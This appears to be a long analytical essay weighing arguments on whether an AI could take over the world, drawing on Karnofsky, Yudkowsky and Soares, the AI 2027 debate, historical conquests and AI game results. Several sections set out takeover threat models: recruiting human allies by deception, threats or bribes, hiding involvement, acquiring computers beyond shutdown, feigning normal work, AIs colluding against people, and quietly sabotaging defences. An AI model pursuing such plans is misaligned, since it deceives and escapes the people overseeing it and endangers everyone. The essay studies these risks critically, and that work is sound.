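In matching pennies, each player can guarantee an average result of zero. If the player who wins when the coins match invents a way to see the other coin before choosing, that player wins a pound every round. In any two-player zero-sum game, a new option can never reduce what a player can guarantee, because the player is free to ignore it. The same is true of the opponent, who could bring the average back to zero by covering the coin. Since both sides can invent moves, the freedom to do so favours whichever side invents faster. A side that can keep its invention secret has a further advantage, because the opponent has no reason to cover the coin without suspecting that it can be seen.

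In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect much of an AI's power to come from new technology. They point out that scientists have sometimes worked out that a machine was possible long before anyone could build it, though they accept that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess the next century's inventions. Their main example is machinery on the scale of molecules, which already exists in living things. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, can assemble a huge variety of structures from genetic instructions.

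They argue that a good engineer could improve on these designs because evolution is slow and can't plan ahead. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3 per cent reproductive advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also gets stuck with old designs. The nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up, about fifteen feet in total, because it developed from a nerve that took a direct route in fish.

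Living things are good evidence that such machines are possible, but not that an AI could build new ones quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the physicist Richard Feynman to show how far ahead a good theorist can see. In 1959, Feynman calculated that the text of every book ever written could fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. By their own figures, a modern two-terabyte memory card holds only 1/57 as much information as that cube would, in a storage element almost five times as wide. So Feynman saw what was physically possible, but a huge industry has not achieved it in more than sixty years. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and that experiments would not delay it much. They may be right about the speed of thought, but faster thinking would not make a factory or a living cell work 10,000 times faster.

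The fictional takeover in their book ends with a superintelligence that has taken its technology to the limits of physics. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they say that the exact technologies are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict that the AI will get close to those limits. Similarly, the winner of a chess game is easier to predict than the moves. The prediction is reasonable for an AI that has already won and has as much time as it likes, but it does not cover how far the AI would get while people could still stop it.

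Predictions that an AI will win by some unknown move are also hard to test, because no list of defences can refute them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" instead of evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since their critics say their own work on AI will destroy the world, but their complaint is fair when it comes to unknown moves. As an indirect test, one team could try to break into a system with the best AI available, while a second team, with a slightly older AI, listed every attack it could think of and defended against them all. If the attackers kept winning by methods not on the list, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would look much stronger.

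### Gaining allies

An AI would need people or machines to act for it. Karnofsky suggests that it could get human help through deception, threats or honest offers, such as a promise to treat its helpers well once it is in charge. It could reward them with inventions or profitable trading strategies. The helpers could rent buildings and computers in their own names, which would make the AI's involvement hard to detect.

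*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, an essay that appeared online in 2025, argues that people are poor judges of what a superintelligence could not do, since some human feats already look impossible to them. It gives five examples:

- Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph showing only blue sky came from Indonesia
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison
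- Stephen Wiltshire, who flew over New York for 20 minutes and then drew it on a sheet nineteen feet long, with the right number of windows
- Magnus Carlsen, who has played ten opponents at once while blindfolded
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone

Guzmán and Voss matter most here because they got what they wanted through other people, while in prison or over the telephone. But readers of the essay found ordinary explanations for both. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while he was in prison, and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. Bank robbers surrounded by police usually have good reasons to surrender, so Voss may only have helped them see those reasons. The other three feats are narrow skills. Rainbolt says his comes largely from practice, and a camera could replace Wiltshire's memory. One reader offered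 a better example: Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who won over enough of his prison guards to contact a terrorist group outside.

Another reader defended the essay by pointing out that a single AI could have many such skills at once, just as language models already know a lot about many fields. This argument is more persuasive than any of the five examples, and it is a good reason not to dismiss a plan just because it sounds impossible. It still doesn't show that an AI could talk a loyal official into treason. Experiments that measure how persuasive AI systems are should count for more than anecdotes about exceptional people.

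Recruiting allies is also risky. Suppose a planner needs ten people, and that each person it approaches joins with probability *a*, reports it with probability *r*, and otherwise does nothing. The chance that it finds all ten before anyone reports it is

$$\left(\frac{a}{a+r}\right)^{10}$$

If three in ten of the people a planner approaches join and one in ten reports the approach, the planner has only a 6 per cent chance of recruiting ten people before anyone reports it. If it picks people so well that three in ten still join but only three in a thousand report the approach, the chance is 91 per cent. Judging people well could therefore matter more than persuading them. A planner could also hire people who didn't know what they were working on and so would have nothing to report.

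People could make recruitment harder by rewarding anyone who reports that the AI tried to recruit them. They could also point out that nobody could hold the AI to its promises after a takeover. That is a strong reason not to accept a promise of later power, but it won't worry someone the AI has already paid.

### Turning early gains into further gains

Money, computers and allies can all help a planner to get more of the same. Suppose one side starts with 1 per cent of its rival's resources and doubles them every year, while the rival's grow by 3 per cent a year. After *t* years, the smaller side has

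$$0.01 \times \left(\frac{2}{1.03}\right)^t$$

times as much as the rival. This reaches 1 after ln 100/ln(2/1.03), or about 6.9 years. Halfway through that time, the smaller side still has only a tenth of its rival's resources, so a rival that judged the danger by present size might not start to worry until there were only three years left.

All this depends on nobody intervening. Even if the rival notices what is happening, it must keep selling the smaller side whatever it needs to grow, such as chips and electricity, and must not copy the methods that make the fast growth possible. The smaller side also has to keep doubling when it is already large. A small company can double its sales for several years by taking customers from others, but a side that already has a third of the world's resources can't keep doubling for long. The table shows how the result changes if one of these assumptions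 changes.

| Change to the example | Time until the two sides are level |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 years |
| The smaller side starts with 0.01% of its rival's resources | 14 years |
| The smaller side grows 20% a year | 30 years |
| The rival grows 50% a year | 16 years |
| One raid destroys nine-tenths of the smaller side's resources | 10.4 years |
| The rival copies the method after three years and also doubles every year | Never |

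Starting a hundred times smaller delays the smaller side by only another seven years. The raid delays it by three and a half years, because resources that double every year soon recover. Raids would have to destroy half of the smaller side's resources every year to stop it growing. Copying the method would help the rival more, since the smaller side would then stay at 7 per cent of the rival's size for as long as both kept doubling.

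In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it makes sense to think humans need a civilisation to conquer the world, but that an AI might not need to match humanity's resources. Even if it does, they expect a superintelligence to have the equivalent of a civilisation very quickly, because once computers can do something at all, they can soon do it fast and in large amounts. That is true of copying software, but every extra copy has to run on a chip that someone has made.

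### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky's main argument requires only very large numbers of systems that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, not a superintelligence. He thinks there may already be enough chips to run that many by the time the first human-level system exists.

He starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing a system able to transform the economy might need. Karnofsky assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing used for training could then run copies for

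$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds}$$

in total, which is about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run around 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's count, that is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions of them.

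The number is very uncertain, because both inputs are guesses about a system that nobody had built. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, though he says that using her central assumptions throughout would give an even larger number. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power as he assumes and training needs stayed the same, there would be about 30 million copies. AI developers have since moved towards systems that do much more computing before they answer, which lowers the number. But 30 million skilled workers who never sleep would still be a formidable opponent, so the argument can hold even if the estimate is quite far off.

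It is less clear what the copies could achieve together. They would share the same blind spots, and Naam's point about diminishing returns applies to them too, since beyond a certain number, extra copies help little with harder problems. They would also start out on computers that people could switch off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks the copies would get round it by acquiring property where nobody could shut them down, perhaps through human allies, or by appearing to carry on with their normal work.

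He also assumes that AI systems would work together against people, so he isn't worried by the objection that the many companies and governments with AI would keep one another in check. If the AIs are all on the same side, he says, what matters is their total strength compared with humanity's. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeovers, questions this assumption in the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Davidson asks why AI systems with different goals would make deals with one another and never with people. A single faction could betray all the others in exchange for a reward. People could put their side of the bargain into a legal contract, while AIs would find it hard to trust another AI that was planning to lie and break the law. Davidson also notes that successful revolutionaries often turn on one another.

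Lukas Finnveden replies that AI systems would try to arrange the takeover so that each kept some power over the others afterwards, and so wouldn't need to trust each other. He doubts that people would offer a large share of the world's future resources, or that they could tell which AI was telling the truth. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, says that any deal between people and a superintelligence would be a sham, because people couldn't enforce it or check that the AI was keeping to it. That objection is serious for a superintelligence but much weaker for the human-level systems in Karnofsky's argument, since people make and enforce contracts with each other every day.

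### Buterin's case for defence

Kokotajlo was discussing a critique of *AI 2027* by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, mostly with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that people who can cure cancer and ageing, as they can by 2029 in the scenario, should also be able to protect people from an epidemic.

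His example is airborne disease. He estimates that filters and ultraviolet lamps could cut transmission fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold cut, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. An epidemic dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Without precautions, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would be just about enough to stop measles, but a tenfold cut would not. Nearly everyone would also need this protection. If half of all infections happened in places without it, transmission would fall by slightly less than half.

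Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would come out of such an attack well. His defences also work only if local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control run physical security, Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and it has not persuaded people that they don't need any.

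He thinks the hacking condition can be met because software security favours the defender in the long run. If everyone has an excellent program for finding bugs, developers can run it before they release their code, leaving attackers little to exploit. He replies to doubters that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* claims. But the copies might be able to write secure code and choose not to.

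Buterin's answer to persuasion is to give people AI assistants that are loyal to them, so that someone facing a brilliant manipulator would have an adviser almost as brilliant. He admits it would be hard to give everyone such an assistant within a few years, but thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

Kokotajlo replies that in this ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The first superintelligences are hostile, and the companies that own them buy up or outcompete their rivals, so every new defence comes from a hostile AI, which could fail to invent the defences that mattered or build them badly. Another commenter, Abram Demski, makes the same point and adds that a superintelligence's real plan would probably be better than any plan Buterin could think of a defence against. Yudkowsky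 doubts that defences would appear in time even without sabotage. He asks where the AI is that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand.

Davidson thinks people might notice the sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to. Kokotajlo answers that experts rarely agree on what the best ideas are. He points out that OpenAI doesn't do most of what outside experts would recommend to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and few people treat this as proof of bad intentions. Finnveden thinks this would change if the whole company distrusted its AI, and Kokotajlo concedes that the situation would then be different.

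Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind a friendly AI could be and still protect people. Kokotajlo thinks six months would probably be too far. Davidson thinks it might be fine, since taking over and installing new defences would both take years of physical work. If AI capabilities doubled every four months, an AI six months behind would be about 2.8 times weaker than the leader, but if they doubled once a year, it would be only 1.4 times weaker. Kokotajlo argues that even then, to survive, a country like France would have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies, as well as resist the attack on its computers.

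Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that more time before superintelligence would leave more room for defence, and that relying on one dominant AI is a mistake. Both think real events would probably be messier than the clean victory in *AI 2027*. The objection about sabotage applies only to defences that a hostile AI would have to design or build. If people were willing to pay, they could install air filters and rewrite their most important software before any AI could stop them.

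## What wars, conquests and careers show about ability and success

Writers on AI risk cite the many wars in which one side was far stronger than the other, since nobody has fought a superintelligence. They also cite conquerors who took empires with a few hundred men, the test scores of company bosses, and the gap between people and other apes. Planning ability was never the only difference in these cases, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the other differences.

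### How often the weaker side wins a war

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted the results of about 200 wars since 1800 between very unequal opponents. He measured each side's strength by multiplying the size of its armed forces by its population. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

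The weaker side won 28.5 per cent of these wars. Its share of wins rose from 12 per cent in 1800–49 to 21 per cent in 1850–99, 35 per cent in 1900–49 and 51 per cent in 1950–99.

The measure makes the gaps sound larger than they were because it multiplies the population ratio by the ratio of soldiers. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent counts as ten times as strong, which is enough to put the war in the dataset. In Vietnam, the United States had about ten times as many people and ten times as many soldiers as North Vietnam. Multiplying those ratios and halving the result gives roughly 50 to 1.

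Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which raises the weaker side's share of wins. Governments that expect to be crushed tend to give in without fighting, so those cases never appear in a list of wars. But he also left out the few wars in which the two sides became much more equal during the fighting. Those wars most resemble the conflict Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which an AI starts with very little and grows.

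### Arreguín-Toft's explanation

Arreguín-Toft thinks the result depends mostly on how the two sides' strategies match. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually with one regular army attacking another. An indirect strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, such as systematic attacks on civilians.

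If both sides choose the same approach, the stronger side should win quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. If they choose opposite approaches, the war lasts until the stronger side's voters or leaders lose patience. In an earlier article with the same title, Arreguín-Toft (2001) reported that the stronger side won 76 per cent of same-approach wars, which lasted 2.7 years on average, while the weaker side won 63 per cent of opposite-approach wars, which averaged 4.9 years.

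The stronger side can also change its approach. When Russia fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859, Chechen fighters attacked Russian columns and disappeared into the forest before the soldiers could respond. The Russians eventually cut down so many trees that they could bring up heavy artillery and destroy the mountain strongholds.

These percentages rest on limited evidence. Adrien Schu's review of the book, the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), reproduces a table from it that has only 22 opposite-approach wars, compared with 151 same-approach ones. With so few, the weaker side's true chance of winning such a war could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. Schu objects that the weaker side's share of victories rose even in same-approach wars, from 7 per cent in the early nineteenth century to 32 per cent after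 1950. Something other than the match of strategies must have helped weaker sides.

Arreguín-Toft's figures suggest that this other factor mattered more. Opposite-approach wars rose from 6 per cent of the total in 1800–49 to 22 per cent in 1950–98. The weaker side was about 40 percentage points more likely to win them, so the change should have raised its share of victories by 6 to 7 points (0.16 × 40), but the share actually rose by 39 points.

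Schu thinks the willingness to go on fighting explains more. Arreguín-Toft concedes that the United States had beaten the Vietnamese communists militarily by 1969, yet they held out until the Americans left. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that large countries generally lose small wars this way, because the weaker side is fighting for its survival and the stronger side can go home. Arreguín-Toft objects that Mack's theory does not explain why weaker sides win more often than they used to, and that great powers sometimes treat small wars as vital. Britain, for example, fought the Boers in South Africa partly because it feared losing India if it lost control of the sea route round the Cape.

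If Mack is even partly right, many weaker sides won in a way that would not work for an AI trying to take over the world, because people facing extinction have nowhere to withdraw to. An AI that only wanted people to stop trying to shut it down might do better, since people could give up and still survive.

The record also gives people little reason to hope that they could resist an AI that is already stronger than they are. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population that supports them, and Arreguín-Toft notes that their strategy can be ruinous if the enemy shows no restraint. In 1900, the Boer commanders narrowly decided to fight on as guerrillas, partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps.

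Arreguín-Toft's figures show that greater resources often fail to bring victory, but not that the winners were better planners, because he did not measure how well anyone planned. Choosing guerrilla warfare was often a good plan, but after Mao Zedong's victory in China, rebels in many countries could simply copy it.

Military strength still matters a great deal. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability as explanations of victory in wars between states, and found relative military capability the most reliable predictor. The two results are compatible because Arreguín-Toft's list also includes many colonial wars, in which the stronger side often fought guerrillas instead of a regular army.

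Lindley and Schildkraut, who built a database to test whether decisions for war are rational, found that countries that started wars won more than 70 per cent of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. The recent record is surprisingly poor, because leaders who start wars usually choose the opponent and the moment. If a wiser leader could have foreseen these failures, a superintelligence could gain a great deal just by knowing which wars not to start. But the figures are also consistent with failures that nobody could have foreseen, in which case a superintelligence would have done little better.

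### What armies do with their numbers

A count of soldiers and weapons leaves out how well an army uses them. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that this has mattered increasingly since about 1900, because weapons have become so deadly that troops who advance in the open die before their numbers can help. Under what Biddle calls the modern system, armies survive by spreading out, using cover, and moving in small groups while other troops fire at the enemy to make them take cover. In defence, they hold positions many miles deep and keep reserves behind them. Superior numbers can be decisive or nearly useless depending on whether each side uses this system. This may be one reason why, as The Dupuy Institute notes, nobody has found good evidence for Lanchester's laws in real battles.

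*Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of Biddle's book, explains that he chose three battles because they seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology. One was Operation Goodwood, in which the British tried to break out of Normandy in July 1944. They had three armoured divisions, far more tanks than the Germans and the support of about 2,000 bombers. But their tanks advanced in dense masses, with too little infantry, against a defence about ten miles deep. The British lost hundreds of tanks and did not break through.

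In March 1918, Germany launched Operation Michael and broke through British lines on the Western Front, although it had no great advantage in numbers or weapons. Neither side had managed anything similar there in more than three years. Within eight months Germany had lost the war. Its better methods had won ground, but only its opponents could replace lost soldiers.

Both battles support the claim that skill can outweigh resources, at least for a while, but the skill belonged to whole armies. The modern system is widely known, yet many armies still can't use it because it requires years of training and officers who trust their juniors to act alone. A brilliant plan would not have given the British tank crews at Goodwood the habit of working with infantry. A superintelligence that had to rely on badly trained human soldiers would face the same problem, though one that directed its own machines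 might not.

### Three conquests by small forces

The most striking examples of weak sides winning come from the early sixteenth century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses them to argue that an AI might take over much of the world from a tiny base. He was replying to people who thought a takeover would require more power than everyone else combined.

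Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 people, and the empire had several million. The emperor received Cortés in the capital, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising then drove him out of the city with heavy losses, but he came back in 1521 and captured it.

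Francisco Pizarro entered the vast Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then captured him in an ambush at their meeting and used him to give orders to his subjects. Pizarro later murdered the emperor and took the capital with the help of some Inca generals. The Spanish did not put down the last resistance until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan the seizure of the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He usually had only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed the plan by 1513. This slightly overstates his success, because he took Goa and Malacca but failed to take Aden, which left his rivals' route through the Red Sea open.

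Kokotajlo accepts that technology was part of the explanation but doubts that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors, who knew the country much better than the Spanish did, would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks the missing factor was cunning. The conquerors could tell which promises they could break and which outrages local people would tolerate, while local rulers often misjudged them badly.

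### Allies, disease and divided empires

Historians emphasise that the Spanish did not conquer Mexico alone. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards at the final siege and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades and had its own reasons for wanting to destroy them.

Smallpox also broke out in Tenochtitlan between Cortés's defeat in 1520 and his return. It killed a large part of the city's population, including Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven Cortés out. In Peru, Pizarro arrived near the end of a civil war between two brothers, after an epidemic that had probably killed their father. When readers such as Matthew Barnett raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might be possible only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the qualification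 after reading three long histories of the period. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave four months after the original essay, he says his overall opinion had not changed.

The table separates the causes as far as the evidence allows.

| Conqueror | Planning | Technology | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Recruited the Aztecs' enemies; took the emperor hostage | Steel, horses, cannons and 13 boats for the lake around the capital | Smallpox struck before the final siege |
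| Pizarro | Seized the emperor, as Cortés had done; set Inca factions against each other | Steel, horses and guns | Arrived during a civil war and an epidemic |
| Afonso | Attacked ports instead of whole empires; used local rivalries | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons | No epidemic or civil war |

Afonso is the best evidence that a small force can succeed without an epidemic, but he also attempted much less. In Mexico, Tlaxcala's history suggests that Spanish equipment mattered a lot. The Tlaxcalans had local knowledge, a large army and every reason to plan carefully, yet they did not defeat the Aztecs until men with steel and horses arrived. Cunning would probably not have been enough for Cortés either if his 500 men had been armed like everyone else.

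Cortés's use of his enemies' divisions was part of his planning, because someone had to notice that the Tlaxcalans might go from opponents to allies. But he did not create those divisions, and he could not have planned the smallpox. A superintelligence would be in a different position if it could start an epidemic itself. Even without an epidemic, it would find many governments that distrusted one another.

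Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick unusual successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. Smaller societies often resisted conquest better. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. An empire with one ruler to capture and many resentful subjects seems to have been easier to conquer than a region with no central government. By that standard, the modern world as a whole looks more like the Maya than the Aztecs, though some countries do not.

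Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' cunning mainly to experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for most of a century. The people they attacked had never seen anything like these attacks. Kokotajlo admits that an AI would have no experience of taking over a world, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that. This is the weakest step in the comparison, because none of his cases shows a side winning through intelligence without experience.

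Kokotajlo also suggests that an AI takeover might look more like a war between two groups of people, one of them with AI advisers that end up in charge, than a war between people and machines. The conquests fit this description well, since most of the fighting in Mexico was between local armies. They show that a small force with modest advantages could take over a large society, which is all he claims. They are weak evidence of how likely this is, because nobody has a full list of the small forces that tried.

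### Chief executives and doctors in Sweden

Conquerors are rare, but thousands of people make long-term strategy for a living. Barak and Edelman use data on such people to support their claim that intelligence matters less in long-term planning. The data come from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, who used Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. The table shows how many standard deviations the average man in each occupation scored above the average for all men.

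| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

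The average head of a large firm was at about the 80th percentile in intelligence, and the average doctor at about the 88th. Yet the firms paid their chief executives three times as much as doctors earned. If very high intelligence greatly helped in running a company, owners who pay that much would probably insist on it. They would have plenty of candidates, because thousands of Americans are more than four standard deviations above the mean, many times the number needed to run the country's hundred largest companies.

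But the average score in an occupation depends on how people get into it. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, which track test scores closely. Company boards look for experience, confidence and contacts, and some chief executives inherit the firm. A low average among chief executives may only mean that boards don't select for intelligence, and they may be wrong not to. To test whether intelligence helps with strategy, someone would have to compare how similar firms performed under more and less intelligent chief executives.

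Heads of larger firms also score higher. The gap between the heads of the largest and smallest firms in the table, 0.45, is bigger than the gap between the heads of large firms and doctors, 0.35. This would fit with intelligence becoming more useful as decisions become more important, but it might only mean that large firms recruit from better universities.

Other traits can keep the average down even if boards choose perfectly. Suppose success as a chief executive depends on the sum of 16 independent traits, all equally important, and intelligence is one of them. If boards pick the best 1 in 1,000 people, those people will average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the total. On each separate trait, they will average only

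$$\frac{3.37}{\sqrt{16}} \approx 0.84$$

That is almost exactly the score of the heads of large Swedish firms. In this example, Barak and Edelman would be right that intelligence explains little of the difference between human executives. But a candidate who was average in the other 15 traits and 20 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would have a total score 20/√16 = 5 standard deviations above the mean, higher than all but about one person in 3.5 million.

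The example assumes that each extra unit of intelligence helps as much as the last, which Barak and Edelman deny. We can't settle this with the Swedish data, because nobody in Sweden is 20 standard deviations above the mean. People are all fairly similar in planning ability compared with what might be possible, so luck and personality can easily decide which of them succeeds. Stockfish, by contrast, beats people at chess because it is so much better at the game. The data are reasonable evidence that a slightly cleverer executive has only a slight advantage, but very weak evidence about a superintelligence.

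### Humans and other apes

A comparison between species covers a much wider range of ability than a comparison between people. Bostrom notes that the fate of gorillas now depends on people, which suggests that a large enough gap in intelligence can outweigh physical strength. The example doesn't show whether people dominate the other apes because individual people are cleverer or because people pass on what they learn.

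Barak and Edelman think that culture matters more than individual intelligence. They estimate that the scientific revolution increased the world's economic output 10,000-fold, although people's brains were no better than those of their hunter-gatherer ancestors. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could use more of other people's discoveries, not because he was cleverer.

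The deaths of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills in 1861 show how little a clever person can do without the right culture. They ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert, although Aboriginal people had lived in the area for thousands of years. Their companion John King was no more intelligent, but he survived because the local Yandruwandha people, who knew how to live there, fed him and took him in.

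But culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes cannot make much use of it. In the 1930s, two American psychologists raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. She learned to use a spoon but never to talk. No chimpanzee raised among people has learned chemistry or taught it to others. People had to be clever in particular ways before they could build up knowledge over generations. Because individual intelligence and culture worked together, it makes little sense to ask how much of human success came from each.

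Barak and Edelman accept that humans passed a threshold that other animals did not, but they doubt that AI will pass another. Their argument comes from computer science. Very simple machines can do only certain calculations, but any machine above a fairly low level of complexity can in principle do every calculation that any other computer can. Past that level, the limit is the resources of the whole system rather than the complexity of each part. They think human society is already such a system, and that since the invention of language it has not been limited by what one person can understand.

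The computer science is correct, but it is about what a machine could calculate with unlimited time and memory. With enough storage, a 1980s home computer could in principle run Stockfish's calculations, but it would run out of time and lose every game. A committee of a thousand amateurs usually can't beat one grandmaster either, because somebody has to see the winning move and persuade the others to play it. Human institutions have similar trouble with ideas that most of their members can't follow.

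If humans dominate mainly because of culture, a single AI that reasoned better than any person would have less of an advantage than the gorilla comparison suggests, because it would be competing with everything that billions of people know and can do together. But an AI trained on much of what people have written would start with far more human knowledge than Newton had, and many copies of it could share what they learned almost at once. It might still lack the practical knowledge that people seldom write down, such as what Pizarro's men learned from earlier expeditions.

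## How AI systems have done in contests closer to the real world

AI systems allow cleaner tests of planning ability than conquests and careers do, because researchers can give every competitor the same start and repeat the contest. Researchers have tested AI systems in war games, simulated businesses, real shops, financial markets and arguments with strangers. None of these systems was a superintelligence, so a failure shows only a limit of AI at the time.

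### War games with hidden pieces and secret deals

In StarCraft II, a computer war game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games, then played against a league of other versions of itself, some of which trained only to find its weaknesses. In January 2019, DeepMind showed matches against two professionals in which AlphaStar won ten games and lost one. It lost the only game in which it had to move its view around the map, as a person must. By October, a version with tighter limits on its view and speed ranked above 99.8 per cent of the game's ranked players. The other 0.2 per cent included the best professionals, so AlphaStar was an expert but did not dominate people as Stockfish does in chess.

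Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They make deals in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta entered its program Cicero in an anonymous online league, where it negotiated with people in ordinary English. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

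Cicero seems to have succeeded mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that found this. So a good planner can do well in a game of alliances without being an especially good diplomat. But because the league was anonymous, the other six players had little chance to join forces against Cicero, as governments might if they recognised a dangerous AI.

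Even a strong player usually fails to win a contest with seven sides. *DipLLM* (2025) gives results for Cicero in games without negotiation, where it played one country against six copies of another program. None of the programs searched ahead. Cicero won 20.5 per cent of its games, compared with 14 per cent (one in seven) for a player no better than the rest. It survived without winning in 50 per cent and lost everything in the remaining 29.

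*AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, about Diplodocus, a second Meta program that played without talking. Diplodocus often chose strategies that experienced players avoid, and one of these strategies got very good results. Zijlstra suspected that he and other experts could raise their average results by adopting it, but he hated the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Human experts had therefore left themselves room to improve, partly because they disliked an embarrassing defeat more than they valued a slightly better average.

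In Stratego, each player secretly arranges an army whose ranks the opponent can learn only by fighting. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned by playing against itself and did not look ahead during games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that DeepNash had reached the level of human experts. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks it third among players on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues reported that a program they had trained for a few thousand dollars was far better than the best human players.

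The newest result of this kind is from Generals.io, a fast online war game in which each player tries to find and capture the other's general on a mostly hidden map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

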